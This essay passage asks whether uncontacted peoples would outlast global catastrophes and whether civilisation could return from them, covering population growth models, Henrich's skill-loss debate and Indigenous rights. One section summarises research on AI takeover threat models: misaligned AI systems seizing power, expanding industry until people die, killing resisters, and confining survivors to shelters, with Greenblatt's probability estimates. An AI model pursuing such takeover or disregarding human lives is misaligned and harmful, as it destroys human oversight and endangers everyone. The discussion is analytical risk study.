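Machines could heat the planet directly, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun, so the heat from human industry makes almost no difference to global temperature. If fusion plants raised the total to 12,000 terawatts, a tenth of what the Sun supplies, the planet would warm by about 6 °C, before counting any effect of the extra water vapour in the air. That is 600 times today's energy use, or a little over nine doublings, and another three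 doublings would bring the total close to the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

The speed of those doublings is therefore crucial. *AI 2027* notes that the human economy doubles every twenty years or so. It suggests that a fully robotic economy might double in less than a year, since a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in that time, and that later machines might double in weeks. Reaching 12,000 terawatts would take more than 180 years at one doubling every twenty years, but only about nine at one doubling a year.

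Remoteness would also give almost no protection if industry grew fast. Suppose factories and solar panels covered 0.01% of the world's land and doubled their area every year. They would cover all of it in a little over 13 years, with half of it developed in the final year. A forest in that half would still be untouched after 12 years, and its people might have noticed nothing, but being hard to reach would have gained them only about a year.

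Critch and Tsimerman describe a slower version in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots take over most jobs and then most political power. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, pollution that is harmless to machines increases, and most people starve. Uncontacted peoples would have an advantage at first, since they buy no food. Farmland is flat, cleared and close to roads, so machines would probably take it before a wet and cloudy rainforest. But pollution could reach the forest through air and rivers years before any factory did, and changes to the climate could dry it out.

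Mining would threaten isolated peoples sooner than solar panels would, because machines would have to go where the ore is. Companies are already clearing the Hongana Manyawa's forest to mine nickel, although the people who buy the nickel have nothing against the Hongana Manyawa, and most of them don't know the group exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has several weak points. Nobody has seen a robotic economy double in a year, and shortages of ore, energy or machine parts might slow its growth long before the oceans warmed. An AI system might also move its industry into space, where there is more energy and nothing to overheat, or might not pursue growth at all. The Argument's reviewer thinks the book argues for its explicit premises at length but barely argues for two others it depends on. The strongest objection is to the step from indifference to extinction, because a system that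 cared about people even slightly might leave them enough to live on.

### Control without mass killing

Ryan Greenblatt develops this objection in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. By a takeover he means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He expects that everyone would die if these systems cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to spare them. But he thinks sparing people would require very little sacrifice. It would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space.

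Even a slight motive to spare humanity could therefore be enough. An AI system might have picked up some concern for people during its training. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* summarises a similar suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano, who compares it to the way humans are somewhat kind to animals. Or the system might expect to trade one day with aliens or other AI systems that would reward it for having spared humanity.

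Yudkowsky replies that an AI would not have a reason to spare people just because doing so took few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers an AI system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, but a stranger who asks him for $77 will not get it.

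The comparison correctly shows that an owner who doesn't want to give something away won't do so just because the loss would be small. But it doesn't show that an AI system would have no wish to give, which is what Greenblatt and Yudkowsky actually disagree about. A refusal to give also doesn't imply a willingness to kill, since Arnault might refuse to send a stranger $77 and still not kill the stranger to get it.

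Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive would fail to save them at about 20%. Together, these give a chance of roughly 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. The motive could fail if the systems were so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, if several were competing and none could hold back without losing out, or if sparing people was such a minor aim that they never acted on it. One reader replied that the chance of even slight concern was no more than 10% to 15%, which would lower the 70% to about 10%.

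Greenblatt estimates that about half of all people would die after a takeover, on average, and that the chance of extinction within 300 years is about 25%. He calls these low-effort guesses on a very speculative subject, but they are useful here because he divides them by cause.

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it causes extinction | Would separation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Very little |
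| AI systems whose goals include killing people or changing them beyond recognition | 4% | Very little |
| The takeover itself, and holding on to power | 5% | Yes, unless the systems go on to seek out survivors |

On these figures, about four-fifths of the extinction risk comes from causes that distance would do little to stop. Separation would protect isolated peoples most during the takeover itself, when AI systems would have reason to kill people who could fight back. Greenblatt expects weaker systems to kill a larger share of the population, since they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Isolated peoples may therefore be relatively safe from a system that is barely strong enough to take over and has many opponents who pose a greater threat.

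Greenblatt points out that an AI system with only a slight concern for humans might destroy the living world and keep people alive in shelters, because preserving the Earth would take more resources. A person from São Paulo would find life in a shelter miserable, but for an uncontacted people it would also mean forced contact, exposure to new infections, and the loss of the land that all their skills depend on. Some of them might live, but their society would probably not survive.

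Of the options Greenblatt considers, scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would use the fewest resources. He does not count this as death if the people agree to it, but nobody could get an uncontacted people's informed agreement without first ending their isolation.

History offers some evidence of how a powerful society treats people when leaving them alone costs little. India could easily occupy North Sentinel Island, but it keeps visitors away. Peru could protect the Mashco Piro's forest at a small cost to its economy, yet in October 2026 it refused to enlarge their reserve. The expense has hardly mattered in either country. These peoples' safety has depended on laws, and on campaigners and officials who thought they had a right to be left alone. The comparison with AI is loose, because the officials were human and could imagine themselves in these peoples' place.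 It gives some support to both sides, because a small amount of concern can protect a people for decades, but that concern doesn't arise just because protection would cost little.

If an AI system took control and left billions of people alive, humanity's survival would not depend on isolated peoples. Their own survival would depend on which resources the new economy took from their land. Illegal logging might end, since it needs human crews and buyers, but demand for metals might lead to more mines like those on Halmahera.

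## If only isolated peoples survived, could civilisation return, and may others count on them?

If every uncontacted person outlived a catastrophe that killed everyone else, about 10,000 people would remain. If their number then grew by a constant share r each year, the time t that they would need to grow from N₀ to N is

t = ln(N/N₀) / ln(1 + r)

| Survivors | Years to reach one million at 3% a year | At 1% | At 0.04% |
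|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 156 | 463 | 11,500 |
| 500 | 257 | 764 | 19,000 |
| 100 | 312 | 926 | 23,000 |

The time a population takes to recover depends much more on its growth rate than on the number of founders. Starting with 100 people instead of 10,000 doubles the time, while growing at 0.04% instead of 3% makes it more than seventy times as long.

### How fast survivors would multiply

The lowest growth rate comes from archaeology. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016) estimated population growth from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. They found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period.

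Foragers and small-scale farmers in recent times have grown much faster. Gurven and Davison (2019), in *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary*, compared ten small-scale societies and found growth rates from 0.2% a year among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa to 3.8% among the Tsimane of Bolivia, with an average of 1.6%. Yet 100 people growing at even 1% a year would have more than 7.5 billion descendants within two thousand years, which never happened in prehistory. Anthropologists call this mismatch the forager population paradox.

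Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, argue that the past and present estimates differ because they measure different things. A population may grow quickly for decades and then crash, but radiocarbon dates are too coarse to show anything but the long-run average. Tax records from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries show such swings among the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland, who then lived mainly by hunting and gathering. Between crashes, their population grew by 1% to 3% a year. One Finnish crash, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and coincided with complaints about scarce game, poverty and hunger.

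Over the long run, the food supply limits forager populations. Gurven and Davison add that population crashes alone could not have held back the fastest-growing societies, because even disasters that multiplied children's deaths by five and adults' deaths by twenty would have had to strike less than ten years apart. They think lower fertility or poorer survival in ordinary years must also have slowed growth.

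People with a nearly empty continent around them would start far below the limit, so 0.04% a year is too low for their first few centuries. If the forest was intact, 1% to 3% would be more realistic, and many Amazonian peoples have grown at 3% or more after contact. Rodriguez cites the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. That is growth of roughly 1.5% a year, although their ancestors could buy food from the farmers around them.

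Foragers would reach the limit fairly soon. If each person needed ten square kilometres, the whole Amazon forest would feed about 600,000 people. Gardeners could live much more densely, but they would eventually reach the limit too. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014), in *The Invisible Cliff*, modelled farmers settling new land and found a period of plenty that ended abruptly in hunger. That period lasts longer when there are few founders and plenty of land, as there would be here.

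In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of interviews, Rodriguez calculates that even if 99.999% of people died, growth of 1% a year would restore today's population in about 1,200 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the growing population would also need enough food. The world had only about a billion people in 1800, after ten thousand years of farming, so a return to eight billion would probably require industry as well as farming.

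### Would farming, cities and industry return?

Ord told the podcast that some people put the chance of recovery from a complete collapse at 99.9% and others at about 10%, on very little evidence. He is cautious but finds the lower figure hard to believe, because civilisation has arisen independently more than five times.

The history of farming supports him. People domesticated plants separately in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. The peoples of the Americas, out of touch with Eurasia for over ten thousand years, also built cities and states and, in Mexico and Central America, invented writing. Hamilton and colleagues write that complex urban farming societies lived along Brazil's coasts and major rivers too, until European colonisation destroyed them.

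But all these origins fall within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago. *Homo sapiens* had already existed for some 200,000 years without farming. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that the ice-age climate was too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air had too little carbon dioxide. If they are right, the separate origins shared a climatic cause, which makes them weaker evidence that farming would arise again in a world that a catastrophe had made colder or less stable. However, a nuclear winter would pass in about a decade, and climate modellers expect the next ice age to be tens of thousands of years away.

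The survivors would also have a head start, because many isolated groups already keep gardens and could collect crops that other people spent thousands of years breeding. Manioc, bananas and potatoes could persist for a while in abandoned fields, but maize would soon disappear because its kernels stay on the cob and need people to sow them. Cattle, pigs and horses already run wild in many places. David Denkenberger, who studies food supply in disasters, told 80,000 Hours that a catastrophe that wiped out the grass family, including wheat and maize, would remove the basis of most past civilisations, though the potato helped support those of the Andes.

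Whether industry would return is harder to judge because, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out to Ord, it arose only once. Britain's methods spread across the world within about a century, before any other region had time to industrialise on its own. History would therefore look much the same whether industry was nearly inevitable or a fluke.

Miners have also taken most of the rich ores and much of the coal that early industries could reach with simple tools. Metal would be the smaller problem, since ruined cities would contain huge amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, and smiths can smelt even rust. Burned coal can't be reused, and although charcoal can replace it for making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil, this takes a great deal of wood. Denkenberger thinks recovery would be possible without easily accessible fossil fuels, but harder. He also worries that survivors might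 become unwilling to trust people outside their families, and he concludes that recovery is likely but not certain.

Ord asks whether survivors would be more likely to rebuild or to die out first, however long rebuilding took. If they have a small, constant chance a of rebuilding each century and a small, constant chance b of dying out, the chance that they rebuild first is about a/(a + b). Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) that the total natural risk of extinction cannot be much higher than 1 in 10,000 per century. At that risk, a 1% chance of rebuilding per century would make eventual recovery 99% likely.

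But his figure applies to a species spread across the world. For a few hundred people in one forest, the risk of extinction might be 5% per century, and at that rate their chance of rebuilding civilisation before dying out would fall to 17%. Growing in number and spreading out in the early centuries would improve their prospects more than any invention.

### Do small populations lose their skills?

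Survivors can build on what they know only if they pass it on. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that small populations have trouble doing so. Suppose N people each try to copy the best net-maker. Most make a worse net than the expert, typically by an amount α. But learners also vary, by an amount β, and occasionally one of them surpasses the expert and becomes the next model. The more learners there are, the more likely this is. Average skill changes in each generation by

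Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

so it holds steady or improves only if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). A craft with an α/β of 5 needs about 83 learners, one with an α/β of 7 about 620, and one with an α/β of 9 about 4,550. By "skill" Henrich meant knowledge as well as technique, as Henrich (2006) later explained.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania after the sea had cut it off from Australia. At European contact the island had about 4,000 people. He counted about 800 of them as possible learners of a given craft, leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. The Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. The Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from the island's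 sites at about the same time. Stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to learn to make, improved slightly.

A cold climate does not explain the losses well, because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived somewhere colder and still had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the example. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easily made by snapping a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are harder to make, and they passed on many songs and stories. Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. The archaeologist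 Bassett has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that their lack of fishing gear would still need explaining.

Their other main criticism is that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents and do not all copy the best expert. Henrich had partly anticipated this by showing that if people copy the expert only some of the time, skills change more slowly but the critical number of learners stays the same. In simulations where children learn only from a parent, or copy whatever is most common, Vaesen and colleagues found that population size made no difference. So the model depends on whether people ever seek out experts, and studies of living societies show that this varies by society and craft.

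Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that tested population size alongside other influences on how complex a society's technology is. Two found that it had an effect, both among people who grew food. The other six found no effect, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered.

At Henrich's proportions, the roughly 750 Mashco Piro would have about 150 learners of a given craft, and a group of 100 people would have about 20. Nobody has measured α or β for a real craft, so the formula cannot predict what either group would lose. Learners in neighbouring groups also count if the groups meet often, which is another reason survivors would do better in contact with one another. On the evidence available, a small people might lose a few difficult crafts over many centuries, but that need not threaten its survival. The Tasmanians lived with few kinds of tools for thousands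 of years, until British colonists took their land.

### What each kind of survivor would know

Most people from an industrial city could not feed, house and treat themselves in a forest as isolated peoples do. Rodriguez expects them to live on leftover supplies for one to ten years while they learn to do this, which she calls the grace period, after Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. But they would bring knowledge that no isolated people has. Many could read and calculate, and they would know that germs cause disease, that vaccines can prevent it, and that moving a magnet past a coil of wire makes a current. Dartnell thinks some useful ideas make sense as soon as somebody explains them, which could save centuries of trial and error.

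If only isolated peoples survived, nobody would be left to explain the books and objects that other societies left behind. The books would be in languages that no living person spoke, and paper rots quickly in humid heat. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, partly because they don't know its language. Objects might be more helpful than books. Someone who has never seen a wheel, a hinge or a pair of scissors can work out what it does by handling it, and the Sentinelese learned to shape iron without being taught. But handling a vial of vaccine or a computer chip would not show them what it was for.

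### What would have survived?

The human species, particular cultures and industrial civilisation are distinct, and one could survive a catastrophe without the others.

| Outcome | Human species | Isolated peoples' cultures | Industrial civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated people survives and keeps its way of life | Survives | One survives | Lost |
| Its descendants eventually build cities and industry | Survives | Changed, perhaps beyond recognition | A new one arises |
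| Millions survive in towns, but disease kills the isolated peoples | Survives | Lost | Survives or returns |

Someone who cares only that humans continue to exist would count all three outcomes as successes. Ord cares most about what humanity could achieve over a very long future, so for him the first outcome is almost as bad as extinction if it never leads to anything more. Someone who values the variety of human cultures would see the third as a terrible loss, and such losses are already happening without a global catastrophe.

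A future without industry could still contain many lives. Suppose ten million people lived by hunting, gathering and gardening, with a life expectancy of 35 years, about the average in Gurven and Davison's ten societies. About 290,000 children would be born each year. Over a million years, roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts, that would be 290 billion people, more than twice as many as have ever been born. Calling this future a failure implies that those lives would be worth little, or that something besides lives matters more.

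A people can also survive while losing much of its culture, and a population count would not show that loss. From the 1950s to the 1970s, Paraguayan farmers and ranchers hunted the Aché through their forests, killed most of the men they caught, and sold women and children into slavery. Those confined to a reservation sang that "the Aché, oh the Aché are no longer Aché at all". About 2,000 Aché are alive today, according to Survival International, and in 2014 they filed a genocide case in Argentina over what happened.

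Survivors may not want to rebuild what was lost, although much of the writing on recovery assumes that they ought to. They might have good reasons to want parts of it. World life expectancy is now more than 70 years, twice that of Gurven and Davison's ten societies, largely because far fewer children die. Only an industrial society could deflect an asteroid. But uncontacted peoples have seen enough of industrial society to avoid it, and if weapons or machines had just killed everyone else, their descendants might reasonably decide not to rebuild it. They would have no obligation to do so, since industrial society took their land and brought them epidemics. In 2020 Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury criticised writers on the end of the world for treating the loss of one mostly white and Western way of life as the loss of humanity's future. Their criticism applies to any definition of recovery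 that requires industry.

### May others count on them?

Kant held that nobody should treat a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Calling isolated peoples a reserve for humanity seems to do that, because it gives them a role they never agreed to and have probably never heard of.

Talk of Indigenous extinction also has an ugly history. In *Dark Vanishings* (2003), the literary scholar Patrick Brantlinger traced "extinction discourse", the nineteenth-century belief that "savage" races would inevitably die out once they met Europeans. Colonists who believed this could treat killing and land theft as part of a natural process. When Truganini, an Aboriginal Tasmanian woman, died in 1876, the colony proclaimed her the last of her people, although other Aboriginal Tasmanians were still alive. Their descendants spent much of the next century trying to prove that they existed. Writers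 who now cast isolated peoples as the last humans on Earth reverse the old prediction, but they may still be interested in these peoples mainly for what their fate means to others.

Indigenous thinkers also object to the assumption that the end of the world lies in the future. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, wrote in 2018 that some Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia. The Brazilian scholars Déborah Danowski and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argue that for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas the world ended five centuries ago. Uncontacted peoples have already survived a catastrophe that other people caused. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that European colonisation reduced Brazil's Indigenous population by more than 95%, compared with the 90% who die in Rodriguez's scenario of a global nuclear war.

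A defender of the research can reply that observing that people might survive a catastrophe does not assign them a role afterwards. An epidemiologist who observes that lighthouse keepers would probably escape a plague has not asked them to repopulate the Earth. This reply is correct, but limited. Working out that the Sentinelese might outlive a pandemic does not wrong them, provided that nobody makes contact with them to investigate.

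The reply is weaker once somebody acts on the fact. Beckstead cites isolated peoples as one reason why new refuges might add little. If governments spent less on refuges for that reason, they would be relying on people whose land they are failing to protect. The isolated peoples might be no worse off, but everyone else would be depending on groups that could be gone within decades. The greater danger to isolated peoples would come from officials who wanted to make them a dependable reserve. These officials might try to vaccinate people without asking them, sample their genes, move small groups together, or stop anyone who wished to leave the forest.

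### Rights that do not depend on being useful

Isolated peoples have a claim to protection that has nothing to do with catastrophes. The United Nations covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, both from 1966, state that all peoples have the right to self-determination. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 (1989) requires governments to recognise Indigenous peoples' ownership of the lands they traditionally occupy. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) adds protection against forced assimilation and removal, and the American Declaration specifically addresses isolation.

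These texts bind some countries more than others. All seven South American countries with uncontacted peoples have ratified Convention 169, but India and Indonesia have not. India and Indonesia have both joined the covenants, with the reservation that self-determination does not apply to groups within an independent state. The two declarations are not treaties, though courts use them to interpret treaties.

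The hardest legal question is consent. The UN declaration requires states to consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent to projects on their land. Survival International argues that because uncontacted people cannot give this consent, international law forbids all outside activity on their land. Lawyers disagree about whether the declaration gives Indigenous peoples in general a veto, and some governments insist it requires only consultation. But a state cannot consult a people that avoids all contact, and it would be perverse to treat their silence as permission, especially when spears crossed over a path fairly clearly signal refusal.

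Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman and leader, makes the case for uncontacted peoples without referring to the rest of humanity's prospects. In his foreword to Survival International's survey, he writes that they "are in their homes because they chose those places!" Leaders of the Kinja, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, said of their uncontacted neighbours: "They are human. They are meant to live there."

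Humanity's survival is a poor reason to protect isolated peoples. It would favour the largest groups over the smallest, lapse as soon as somebody built a good enough bunker, and give people a reason to oppose any group that decided to end its isolation. From at least 2006, FUNAI protected 8,000 hectares of forest in Rondônia, Brazil, for one man, the last of a people whose name no outsider ever learned. He hunted, kept small gardens and refused every approach until he died in his hammock in 2022. The forest was worth protecting because it was his home, even though he could not have continued the human species.
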